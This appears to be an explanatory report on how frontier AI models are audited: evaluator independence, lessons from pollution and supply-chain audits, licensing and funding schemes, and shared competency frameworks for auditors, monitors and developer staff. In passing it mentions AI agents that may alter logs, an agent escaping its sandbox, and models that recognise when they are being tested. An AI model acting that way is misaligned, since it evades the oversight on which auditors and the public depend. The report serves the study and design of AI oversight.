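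Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. It is evaluating Anthropic for a fee, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass that test because it is large enough to survive losing one client. The evaluators' open letter described by Tom's Guide also opposes other significant commercial business with the company, and Accenture would probably fail that stricter test. The stricter test seems right, because a bad report would hurt the partners who sell Anthropic's products even if it barely affected Accenture as a whole.

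Official criteria may eventually replace some of these private ones. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the EU's AI Office asked experts for advice on independence and qualifications for external evaluators.

### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution audits in India provide good evidence on whether auditors' personal honesty matters more than the arrangements they work under. In the state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

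The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. A random 233 of them moved to a new system, and the others kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. Plants no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

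Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while independent measurements found that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their character can't have changed between one plant and the next, so this is strong evidence that the structure made the difference. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the first three were introduced together.

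The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI too, because an auditor whom the audited company chooses and can drop has a reason to please it, whether she measures soot or a model's hacking ability. The 80% figure doesn't carry over, partly because AI audits are harder to repeat. A technician can return to the same chimney with the same instrument, but a second AI auditor needs the same version of the model, the same budget and the same access, and even then two competent teams could honestly disagree. METR couldn't run the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated it. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, a regulator that could punish plants, and enough auditors for random assignment to work, while frontier AI has few auditors and hardly any agreed limits.

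Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, many AI evaluators are non-profits that take little or no money from the developers they evaluate. Developers influence them more through access than through payment, so a reform that copied only Gujarat's central fund would leave much of that influence in place.

### What the supply-chain audits add

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied a larger set of audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). They analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one auditing company, which checked suppliers in 66 countries against codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, pay and safety. Auditors reported fewer violations when

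- someone on the team had audited the factory before;
- the team had less training or experience;
- the team was all male;
- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

The study was observational. The researchers adjusted for many differences between factories, but suppliers that pay for their own audits may still differ in ways the data don't capture. The result on payment is more believable because it agrees with Gujarat's. The result on training suggests that good incentives aren't enough, since an independent novice can still miss obvious problems. That should apply at least as strongly to AI, where problems are harder to see than a blocked fire exit. Nobody knows how much training would help AI auditors, because there is no comparable set of AI audits in which to count violations.

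The finding about repeat visits raises a problem for embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need the access of an employee. Apollo is probably right about access, but an evaluator who spends a year working beside the people she examines is also likely to get to know them better than any factory auditor knows a factory's staff. According to Clubic, Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

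An evaluation organisation could reduce the risk by replacing the members of an embedded team one at a time. Replacing everyone at once would lose too much knowledge. METR's investigators discovered only on their third visit to OpenAI that they had mistaken an agent's name for a phase of a project.

Both studies measured how well auditors reported problems that somebody had already defined. An AI auditor often has to invent the test, and paying her for accuracy won't make her ask a question nobody has thought of. To do that, she needs scepticism, curiosity and enough time to follow up an odd result. Rules seem to help less with this than with stopping auditors from giving convenient answers.

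### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating agencies

Some advocates propose a market built on these principles, in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private verifiers. Developers who submit to a verifier gain some protection from liability, and a verifier that fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, promotes one version. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar one in which the private regulator could also impose penalties.

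Private auditing is attractive because elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable and specialists work out how to measure it. Private bodies can usually hire faster than governments and pay more, and competition might push them to develop better tests. Speed matters because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

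The policy researcher Keller Scholl expects AI verifiers in such a market to offer the minimum that the rules allow, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. If one agency refused the top rating, a bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies were certified by the government, but being strict would have lost them business at once, while the penalties for being lax came years later and never threatened their survival.

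He also doubts that buyers would demand better. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code, but a company that buys an AI model may see light oversight as a sign that the developer focuses on useful features. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than the buyer.

The threat to revoke a lax verifier's licence may not be credible, although supporters can reply that revocation would close a firm that does nothing else. In Scholl's examples from accountancy, governments have deliberately avoided destroying large firms because so few remain, and the accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Even fewer firms can test frontier models, so a regulator might hesitate to close one.

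The state could also assign verifiers at random, so that developers can't choose their own. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition meant to improve the tests. But verifiers can still compete on accuracy. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, auditors couldn't win business by pleasing a plant, but they earned more for accurate work. A state could give more or better-paid assignments to verifiers whose findings are confirmed when a second team repeats part of the audit. This would require officials who can judge the repeat audits, and enough access to perform them.

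The comparison with credit ratings may even understate the problem with AI auditing. Enough loans eventually default to show which ratings were wrong, but a model that verifiers wrongly passed may cause no visible harm for years, or may cause harm only once, on a large scale. Concern for their reputation does little to keep verifiers careful when mistakes stay hidden for so long. Scholl's article makes a strong case against letting developers choose their verifiers, but it doesn't show that licensing would fail if somebody else chose them, and it offers no alternative for comparison.

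### Pooled funding and state assignment

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the fund's founding members and provide the first money. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who also sees a parallel with bond ratings, wants governments to contribute as well. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic supports the idea in principle but pays Accenture directly.

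A pooled fund would stop any one developer from cutting off an evaluator's income after a bad report. It could also support small groups, and specialists in harms that no developer wants to pay someone to study. However, if the industry's own forum controlled the grants, evaluators would have to please all the developers instead of one. The fund would need trustees from outside the industry and contributions that a company couldn't withdraw in protest.

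Pooled funding also leaves the developer free to choose its evaluators. METR already has independent funding, but it still has a reason to be cordial because it hopes for future access. State assignment, which California's advisers have recommended considering, addresses that problem more directly. If an official assigns an evaluator's next audit, she doesn't need the developer's goodwill, provided the law also guarantees her access. Without that guarantee, the developer could admit her but show her very little.

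Assignment also has weaknesses. Suppose a state has five qualified organisations and needs one to test a model's biological abilities. Two have no biologists, one has a recent employee of the developer on its team, and another is busy. Only one candidate is left, so the official cannot choose at random. Officials can also have improper motives, such as protecting a large local employer or punishing a company that the governor dislikes. Published criteria and a record of each choice would make such motives easier to detect.

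A state could adopt both reforms, as Gujarat did in the experiment. A compulsory levy could fund the audits, an agency could assign them to qualified organisations with no conflicts of interest, and a second team could repeat a sample of them. Until there are enough auditors, the agency could start with the repeat checks, which need fewer people. These checks would also give it a record of whose audits are reliable before it has to choose auditors itself.

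Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan instead fears that companies will stage voluntary tests to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Publishing the work would help with both problems. The Canadian guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, proposes that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. An auditor who expects competent outsiders to repeat her tests has a practical reason to do more than the minimum.

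## What should the three groups share, and how is such a set designed?

A second team can repeat an auditor's test only if it understands the auditor's records. The engineer who kept the logs and the civil society monitor who reads the published summary need some of the same understanding, though they use it differently. That is a reason to teach all three groups some of the same things, but someone has to decide which. Almost anyone would list "ethics" and "technical skills", but these terms are too broad to determine what to teach.

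A designer can reach a more useful list in six steps: analyse the tasks, describe each competency as an observable action, set levels, consult practitioners and affected people, try the set on real work, and revise it as models change. The steps overlap, and the designer will often need to return to the task analysis after a failed trial.

### Starting with the tasks

Suppose the designer follows one document, the report on the imagined coding model's hacking test, through all three groups. An engineer records how she set up each of the 50 runs and that the model failed every one. The external auditor compares her account with the logs and decides whether it supports the developer's claim. The monitor sees a paragraph in the system card and asks what it leaves out. All three need to know that 50 failures on one simulated network are little evidence of how the model would perform on other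 networks, but only the engineer needs to know how to stop the company's software from deleting old logs.

Job titles are a poor starting point for a shared set of competencies. The organisation behind the Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA), an international list of digital skills, warns that a title such as "AI auditor" does not define what someone is accountable for. Job advertisements are an incomplete guide. The European standards body CEN based its profiles of AI professionals on the competences that the labour market demands. This works well for data engineers, whom many firms hire, but it would probably miss much of a monitor's work, because few employers advertise for someone to compare two versions of a safety framework.

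Mistakes are often a better source of competencies. METR's investigation at OpenAI involved a narrow first batch of transcripts and a misread agent's name. These mistakes suggest two candidate competencies: finding out how someone selected the evidence, and checking unfamiliar terms with an insider.

The designer then has to decide which tasks are really the same. Owotogbe and colleagues faced this problem when they compiled requirements for audits of robustness, meaning an AI system's ability to keep working acceptably when conditions change. They merged requirements that differed only in wording, and kept them separate if merging them would have lost a distinct responsibility, type of evidence or decision.

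Only part of a competency such as "handles sensitive information" should be shared. Members of all three groups should store such information safely, share it only with people entitled to it and report their own mistakes. But a developer's manager approves redactions, an auditor judges whether a redaction misleads readers, and a monitor decides whether a date would expose her source. These decisions differ, so the abilities they require should stay separate.

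### Rewriting a vague statement

First drafts tend to contain statements like "Understands the limitations of AI evaluations". Two assessors could watch someone work for a day and disagree about whether she does. The designer can repair the statement by answering four questions:

1. What does the person do? She reads a test report and judges the claim that the developer bases on it.
2. What does she have to work with? The report, the claim and one hour, without help.
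3. What must her answer contain? The model version, number of runs, computing budget and safeguards, or a note that the report omits them, and the weaknesses that could change the conclusion.
4. What counts as failure? Missing a weakness that would reverse the conclusion, or treating a trivial flaw as proof that the claim is false.

The statement then becomes: "Given a test report and the claim based on it, the person identifies the model version, number of runs, computing budget and safeguards within an hour, noting any that are missing. They then explain in writing which weaknesses could change the conclusion and which could not."

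This version is clumsier than the original, but assessors can mark it. The final clause matters because people can easily look rigorous by listing every imaginable flaw.

Existing frameworks also need some of this work. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for AI Assurance / AI Governance Role Archetypes* lists "key signals" for each level of a role. Many are nearly observable, such as reporting findings in line with defined audit standards, but others are not, such as providing "authoritative, independent challenge" to senior management. An assessor could instead look for a written objection, sent before a decision takes effect, that names the decision, the evidence against it and what would resolve the dispute.

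Brundage and colleagues suggest judging audit quality partly by whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Designers can check the wording of a competency statement in the same way. If two trained assessors often disagree about the same performance, the statement probably needs rewriting.

However, precise wording can narrow what candidates learn. Brundage and colleagues raise Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to optimise for a measure once it becomes a target. If the standard names five weaknesses of tests, candidates will learn those five and may not notice a sixth. The designer can reduce this risk by keeping the statement general, listing current weaknesses separately as examples, and updating them often.

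### What a level describes

A competency level can describe how well someone does a task or how much she is responsible for. The two don't always rise together, since an excellent tester may never lead an audit, and a lead auditor may be responsible for biological tests she couldn't run herself.

The *Practising Auditor Competency Framework* from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, covers technical knowledge, understanding of the audited organisation, non-technical skills such as communication, and professionalism. In each area it describes what financial auditors need at three career stages: when newly qualified, as managers, and as "responsible individuals", who sign audit reports for their firms. A separate scale of attainment runs from competency through proficiency to expertise. Newly qualified auditors and managers aim for the first level in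 the competencies for their own stage, and responsible individuals aim for the third.

The ICAEW framework is voluntary, and auditors grade themselves, with examples, about once a year. Self-grading helps them plan their training but gives others only weak evidence of their competence, because someone who overlooks badly designed tests is unlikely to realise it. ICAEW also built on an established profession, with qualifications that its members already hold and an international standard for the partners who lead audits. Frontier AI auditing has neither, so a designer can copy the framework's structure but will also have to develop the qualifications and the standard.

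SFIA's scale has seven levels of responsibility, from following instructions to setting an organisation's strategy. An independent AI auditor at level 4 carries out planned checks under direction and is accountable for their accuracy. At level 5, she plans and leads audits and is accountable for the quality and independence of the conclusions. At level 6, she sets the audit strategy and challenges top management. An auditor who moves from level 4 to level 5 takes on more responsibility but may be no better at reading logs.

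SFIA describes four roles: building and operating AI systems, governing them, helping an organisation adopt them, and auditing them independently. An engineer may install software that monitors a model, a governance lead may make sure the company requires it, and an auditor may check that it works. All three need to understand monitoring, but SFIA keeps their roles separate because an engineer who audits her own software is not independent.

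SFIA distinguishes skills, which cover the work someone is responsible for, from literacy, which is what they need to understand about the work of people in related roles. Governance staff should be able to interpret logs and model documentation without running the model, and engineers should know what regulators expect and why controls exist. Much of what auditors, monitors and developer staff could share is this kind of literacy. For example, monitors need to understand release decisions, although they never make them.

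The four roles leave two gaps. The audit role begins at level 4 and the engineering role at level 1, so there is no beginner's route into auditing. SFIA also places independent audit in the "third line". In this model of company governance, the first line develops and runs the AI system, the second manages its risks, and the third is internal audit (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023, *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*). An external auditor could adapt SFIA's description fairly easily, but none of the four roles fits a monitor who has no access and reports to the public.

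Ema and colleagues took an early step towards a shared core. They expected both internal and external auditors to have expertise and independence, and set further requirements for external auditors only, covering the audit organisation and its legal liability.

### Role profiles and a proposed accreditation programme

CEN's *AI Professional Role Profiles and Educational Profiles* (CWA 18398, June 2026) describes AI roles and links them to educational profiles, which set out what students should learn for each role at different levels. It is a workshop agreement, which is quicker to produce than a full European standard and has less authority.

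Several roles match the work of developers' staff, including the AI Safety Specialist, the AI Compliance Officer and the AI Incident Response and Reporting Lead. The AI Quality and Evaluation Specialist is the closest to a tester. In SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles*, junior staff can start in this role at level 3, where they carry out evaluations and report problems. The specialist plans evaluations at level 4, leads evaluation practice across projects at level 5 and sets the organisation's approach at level 6.

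A frontier developer would still have to add a lot. SFIA's summary of level 4 refers to evidence on robustness, fairness, explainability and compliance, which would apply to a bank's credit-scoring model as well as to a hacking test. It omits elicitation, and a low hacking score is only reliable if the elicitation was done well. In the February draft of CWA 18398, the role profiles took up about 90 pages and the educational profiles about 270. This detail helps a college write a course, but someone has to keep it up to date.

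EN 18274, a full European standard for AI ethicists, followed in August. It divides competences into knowledge, skills and attitudes and relates them to the ethicist's tasks, according to *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026) from EVS, Estonia's standards body. The standard is a good precedent for including values in the shared set, because an assessor can observe an attitude more easily when it is tied to a task.

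Brundage and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program. Its foundation tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity or biosecurity. An audit organisation could gain accreditation based on its credentialed staff and quality management system, and governments might require this accreditation for some purchases. People without credentials could still fill limited roles in audits, such as technical analysis.

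The paper also proposes extra training for academics, from graduate students to professors, many of whom already have the technical skills. This could enlarge the field faster than training beginners. It would also bring in people who have never worked for a developer, although some may hope to.

| Design | Whom it describes | How it sets levels | Who judges the person | Main gap for a shared set |
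|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAEW's framework | Financial auditors | Three career stages and three degrees of mastery | The auditor herself | Relies on an established profession |
| SFIA's AI assurance roles | People in four roles around an organisation's AI | Up to seven levels of responsibility | Usually an employer | No role for monitors |
| CWA 18398 | AI professionals of many kinds | Role profiles linked to educational levels | Employers, educators or certifiers who adopt it | Covers AI work in general, not frontier audits |
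| Programme proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Frontier AI auditors | A foundation tier and specialist endorsements | An accreditation body that does not yet exist | Covers auditors only |

The most useful features to combine in a shared set are SFIA's separation of understanding from accountability and the accreditation programme's small foundation with optional specialities. A field this small probably doesn't need both of ICAEW's scales.

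### Whom to consult

The workshop that wrote CWA 18398 began in May 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Draft CWA for comment* (2026) gave the public 30 days, until 5 April, to respond to a draft of more than 400 pages. Unlike a large company, a three-person charity probably can't assign someone to read that much. CEN-CENELEC's *A new CEN Workshop Agreement to support AI skills and professionalism* (2026) names individual experts, companies and research institutions as participants, and CEN acknowledged in the draft that the agreement did not necessarily include everyone with a stake.

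The robustness study by Owotogbe and colleagues is a better guide to what consultation can achieve. The researchers drew 43 requirements from 74 earlier studies and simplified the wording of their questionnaire after feedback from eight people who tried it. They then invited 1,720 practitioners, and 128 gave usable answers. Respondents agreed with the requirement in about 81% of all ratings and, as a group, rejected none of the 43.

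The written comments were more informative than the ratings. Of 586 comments, 394 led the researchers to refine a requirement, and only two identified a missing one, on how auditors should deal with models, data and software from outside suppliers. The ratings alone would not have revealed this gap. The researchers found support for the concern in the earlier studies and added a 44th requirement.

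However, around four in five respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. The researchers recruited them through GitHub and LinkedIn, where people harmed by AI systems were unlikely to hear about the survey. Support was lowest, though still 76%, for the requirements on whom to involve in an audit, including affected people, independent auditors and outside experts. Support for the other requirements was only slightly higher, but practitioners alone shouldn't decide how important it is to involve outsiders.

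Agreeing with a sensible statement also takes no effort, so a designer would learn more by asking practitioners to cut a list of 20 competencies to 12 and explain what they removed. The owner of a firm that lost its customer records to a coding model may have nothing to say about draft wording, so the designer should instead ask her what investigators failed to ask. The designer should pay for her time and show her what changed because of her answers.

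Britain's planned skills framework may come closest to this kind of consultation. The government has convened an AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* lists civil society among the consortium's members, alongside industry, professional bodies, standards organisations and independent experts. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* says the framework will describe good practice in different assurance roles and help form the basis for later certification.

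The consortium launched in June 2026 and has a year to produce the framework. It should save time by considering existing frameworks for cybersecurity, data science and internal audit, as BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says it will. But the framework is for auditors and covers AI assurance in general, so it may not suit civil society monitors, even though civil society members will help to write it.

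### Trying the set and keeping it current

A set of competencies can be clear and popular without changing how anyone works. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their requirements in real audits.

A designer could first test the draft standard on exercises based on past cases. One exercise could give people invented transcripts of AI agents, with the same defect as the first batch METR received, and record who asks how the company selected them. If people who meet the standard ask no more often than people who fail it, the standard measures something other than the ability to examine evidence. The next trial should use live work, because people reading old transcripts face no deadline or pressure from a manager who wants the release to go ahead.

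Revising a competency set is difficult. CWA 18398 took 13 months from the first meeting to publication, and a frontier developer can release several major models in that time. CEN did not claim that its classification would last. It calls the document a "living reference point" and included criteria for adding roles.

Brundage and colleagues recommend durable goals and changeable practices for audits, and competency sets could follow the same principle. "Checks whether anyone could have altered the logs" is still a sensible requirement after the Hugging Face break-in, but "anyone" now has to include the agents themselves. The designer could revise the examples for each competency statement after every serious incident, and the statements themselves every two years or so. People who already hold a credential would then need a short update rather than a new examination.

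### Training for each role

Two of the robustness requirements of Owotogbe and colleagues concern competence. The first is that an audit should combine the expertise its subject needs, which may include machine learning, software, security, statistics, law, auditing and knowledge of the field where the system operates. If some expertise is missing, the auditors should state how that limits their conclusions.

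The second requirement is that people should receive training for their own role. Auditors, developers, system administrators, users and domain experts make different decisions, so they need to know different risks, methods and tools. The training should change as attacks, tools and laws do, and may include practical exercises, simulated failures or examples from audits. In the survey, 83% of the ratings for these two requirements were favourable.

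For the imagined coding model, a safety tester would learn to attack the system, an administrator would learn to protect its logs, and a small firm that uses it would learn to recognise and report a failure. This division is sensible, but it does not specify what all three should learn.

### A possible shared core

The matrix below is this reference's own synthesis of the role needs described in earlier sections. No organisation has adopted or tested it. It uses three levels:

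- **Level 1:** follows other people's work and asks useful questions about it.
- **Level 2:** does the work alone to the stated standard.
- **Level 3:** designs the approach and answers for other people's work.

| Competency | External auditors | Civil society monitors | Developer staff | Shared core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading evaluation evidence | 2 | 1 | 1; safety staff 2 | Level 1 |
| Knowing how developers make release decisions | 2; lead auditors 3 | 1 | 1; internal auditors 2 | Level 1 |
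| Finding out how a system harms people | 1 | 2 | 1 | Level 1 |
| Handling sensitive information | 2 | 2 | 2 | Level 2 |
| Stating uncertainty and limits | 2; lead auditors 3 | 2 | 2 | Level 2 |
| Keeping records that a stranger can follow | 2 | 2 | 2 | Level 2 |
| Designing and running model tests | Specialists 3 | Product testers 2 | Safety testers 3 | No |
| Protecting one's independence | 2 | 2 | Internal auditors 2 | No |

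The core contains two kinds of competency. Level 1 covers what everyone should understand about other people's work, which is close to what SFIA calls literacy. Level 2 covers what everyone does in their own work. For example, an engineer keeps test logs, an auditor keeps working papers, and a monitor keeps her prompts and the dates she used them. A stranger should be able to reconstruct what happened from each set of records.

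The same applies to uncertainty. After 50 failures in 50 comparable runs, the engineer, the auditor and the monitor should all report that the model's success rate on this simulated network is probably below about 6%, not that the model cannot hack. The monitor may need an engineer's help with the calculation, but she is responsible for not overstating the result.

Some entries are debatable. Someone who thinks companies can too easily mislead monitors would require monitors to reach level 2 in reading evaluation evidence, but this would exclude people who know a great deal about harm and little about testing. Knowledge of harm is in the core for all three groups partly because engineers and auditors are more likely than monitors to lack it.

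Independence is not part of the shared core because most employees can't be independent of the company that pays them. An internal auditor can be independent of the team she examines, but not of the company. Employees can still be candid, and they need to be in order to state uncertainty and keep good records.

The levels in the matrix are all minimums for individuals. A team needs skills beyond these minimums. For example, if every auditor on a team had exactly these levels, none of them could test a model for biological dangers.

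### What sharing would make easier

With a common core, the three groups could check one another's work more easily. Owotogbe and colleagues found that terms such as "robustness" and "failure" mean different things in engineering, law and management, so an auditor, a developer and a regulator may read the same claim differently. "Run" and "attempt" could cause similar confusion in a hacking test. If a developer reports 50 runs and lets the model submit ten answers in each, a monitor who takes a run to mean one answer will misunderstand the result. Agreed terms would also help her notice that the system card omits these numbers.

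People could also move between roles with less retraining. An engineer who joins an audit organisation would already know how to keep records and state limits, and would mainly need to learn about independence and tracing decisions. A monitor who became an auditor could build on what she knows about harm. In a field with so few auditors, easier movement between roles could matter as much as new courses for beginners.

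There is little direct evidence for either benefit, because nobody has compared groups that share a core with groups that don't. The case rests on reasoning and on the example of financial auditing.

### What sharing could damage

If current and former employees of developers write the shared core, auditors and monitors may learn the companies' assumptions along with the facts. For example, if a popular course taught that ten attempts are enough for a hacking test, the engineer would make ten attempts, the auditor would approve the test and the monitor would see nothing wrong, even if ten were too few.

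Shared training could lead all three groups to miss the same flaws. Suppose the engineer, the auditor and the monitor each overlook a certain flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three overlook it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always overlook it together, because they learned the same mistake from a shared course, the figure is 20%. Even if the course halved each person's error rate, all three would still miss the flaw in 10% of cases, far more than 0.8%.

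Real groups fall somewhere in between, and the example overstates how well the unshared system works, because a monitor often can't see the flaw at all. But it is still a good reason for the groups to share methods of recording and reading evidence, while each group judges for itself how much evidence is enough.

A shared list could also narrow the questions people ask. The matrix above is based on a release decision and a hacking test, so it suits dangerous abilities better than discrimination or harm to workers. Examiners trained on it might come to see those subjects as outside their job. A competency about harm helps only if its examples go beyond hacking and biology.

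Small organisations could suffer most, because a course that is routine for a large consultancy might take a three-person group away from its work for weeks. If developers then gave access only to people with the credential, or journalists quoted no one else, critics would in practice need a credential that was meant to be voluntary.

### Separate modules and limited roles

Recognising each competency separately would help reduce the cost. A monitor could be recognised for reading evaluation evidence without studying audit methods, and a biologist could qualify to handle sensitive information before joining her first audit. The foundation tier in the proposed accreditation programme is a single package for auditors. Dividing it would work better for three groups, because everyone could take the short common modules and only auditors would have to take the rest.

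Different people should also write different modules. Developers' engineers know how tests fail, monitors know how companies phrase commitments, and harmed customers know what a test leaves out. If monitors taught engineers about harm, each group would at least pass its assumptions to the other. Brundage and colleagues want the board of the body that oversees auditors to include significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and the group that maintains a shared core could adopt the same rule.

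Limited roles for people without credentials would let the audit draw on their knowledge. A retired power-station engineer could judge whether a simulated attack on a control room is realistic, even if she has never tested a language model. The lead auditor would define her task, give her only the information it requires and take responsibility for how the team uses her judgement. Beginners could start under the same arrangement with supervised work on logs, which would provide the entry route into auditing that SFIA's levels lack.

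It also has two weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues mention that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, though having to sign the findings might discourage this. Affected people might also be named in the report although nobody acted on what they said. The audit team should tell each of them in writing how it used their evidence, and let them attach a short statement of disagreement to the report.

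Credentials are most justified for people who want privileged access, because a careless examiner can do real harm with an unreleased model. They are much harder to justify for monitors who work from public documents. These monitors should be free to use the modules, ignore them or argue that they are wrong.

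## How does public-sector AI training differ?

Governments have been writing AI competency frameworks for their own staff since at least 2022. Anyone designing a shared core for auditors, monitors and developers' staff might be able to borrow from these frameworks, but how much would fit depends on which public servants each one describes. A council officer who buys a chatbot, a regulator who supervises its seller and a government scientist who tests the underlying model all need to know about AI, but the scientist's work is much closer to a frontier auditor's than the council officer's is.

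### Officials who buy or use AI

The Broadband Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Competencies for Civil Servants* (2022) came from a working group that the heads of UNESCO and Nokia chaired. It has 14 skills in three domains:

- **Digital planning and design:** identifying problems, systems thinking, strategic foresight and agile strategy.
- **Data use and governance:** digital literacy, data-driven decisions, open data, privacy and security, law and ethics, and AI fundamentals.
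- **Digital management and execution:** attention to people's needs, iteration, agile execution and digital leadership.

Each domain has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level. The commission wants every civil servant to have a basic grasp of all 14 skills. For example, they should be able to discuss which problems machine learning suits and how it might affect jobs. A further, AI-specific level covers finding problems AI could help solve, anticipating where the technology is heading and developing prototypes.

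The framework also lists five attitudes: trust, creativity, adaptability, curiosity and experimentation. An auditor needs curiosity too, but some of the others could conflict with her work. Trust here includes sharing data with colleagues and building long-term relationships, whereas an auditor often has to keep information from colleagues and check what a friendly manager tells her. Experimentation means taking calculated risks and accepting that some projects fail. That is good advice for a council trying out an online form, but if an evaluator's agent escapes its sandbox, it may damage someone else's server.

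The commission tells governments to assess the risk of vendor lock-in (becoming too dependent on one supplier to leave) when companies offer them training. But it also invites companies to help train civil servants, and it includes creating "tech-friendly legislation" where necessary among the legal skills it describes. A developer can reasonably teach a clerk to use its product, but it would be a poor choice of teacher for an auditor learning how much testing is enough.

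*Competences and governance practices for artificial intelligence in the public sector* (Medaglia, Mikalef and Tangi, 2024) is a report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It identifies 56 competences, of which 25 are technical, 16 managerial and 15 in policy, law and ethics. It also sorts them into 12 literacy competences ("know-what"), 28 operational ("know-how") and 16 attitudinal ("know-why"). For an office that uses the imagined coding model, know-what might be understanding that the model can delete files, know-how being able to restrict its permissions, and know-why a willingness to ask whether the office needs the model at all.

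The report adds 34 governance practices on the view that skills and procedures reinforce each other, since skilled staff set up better procedures and those procedures help keep their skills current. The same applies to an audit organisation, where a tester may know that ten attempts are too few, but it helps to have a review at which somebody asks her whether they are enough.

The researchers reviewed 48 documents, held a workshop with 40 participants and conducted 19 interviews at seven public organisations that were adopting AI, including the city of Amsterdam and Italy's social security institute. The sample suits a study of how to adopt AI well, but people who had fought a supplier for information, or been harmed by an automated decision, might have named other skills.

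Later EU work has kept the same purpose. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion paper on AI in public administration* (2025) discussed the report two months after its release. A more recent EU report, summarised in CADE's *EU report calls for structured adoption of generative AI across public administrations*, describes how an administration can move from first experiments to full use, with staff training and oversight along the way.

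The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which guides federal agencies on hiring, defines competence job by job. In 2020 Congress told it to identify the skills that federal AI posts require. OPM published a list in 2023 and a competency model and hiring guidance in 2024. Its fuller 2026 guidance is for information technology staff in general. *Federal Workforce Competency Initiative* (Kupor, 2026) introduces general and technical competencies for these staff, with profiles for different grades. More than 24,000 federal employees and supervisors answered a survey on the importance of 84 competencies. Each agency must still analyse its own jobs to decide which technical skills those jobs require and at what level.

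Frontier auditing is too small a field for this method, and surveying people in established jobs would miss tasks that hardly anyone does yet.

For ordinary users, OPM's *2026 AI Training* offers downloadable modules on AI basics and on using AI responsibly and effectively in government. The file names are dated August 2025. Introductory material that old can still teach a clerk to keep personal data out of a chatbot, but a course on drawing out a model's hacking ability would be badly out of date.

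### Regulators

Regulators supervise organisations that may have reasons to hide things, so their needs are closer to an auditor's. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 study commissioned by the British government, draws on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. It distinguishes regulating other people's AI from using AI to regulate, and finds gaps in both, from individual knowledge to coordination across the whole system. Interviewees wanted a shared vocabulary and a map of where AI was in use and which uses no regulator covered.

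The institute proposed a politically independent hub that regulators could join voluntarily to train staff, build shared tools and pool scarce experts. Pooling experts is sensible, since a medicines regulator and a transport regulator don't each need their own specialist in whether AI models can tell when they are being tested. The government later offered £10 million to build regulators' AI expertise, but the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative on AI standards, judged that the regulatory system as a whole would need more.

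*The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* lets a regulator grade its own capability in outline, for each stage of the regulatory process, or for each activity within a stage. The grades describe the organisation rather than individual employees, which helps a chief executive decide whom to hire. But the tool has the same weakness as ICAEW's self-grading, since staff who have never heard of elicitation are unlikely to report it as a gap.

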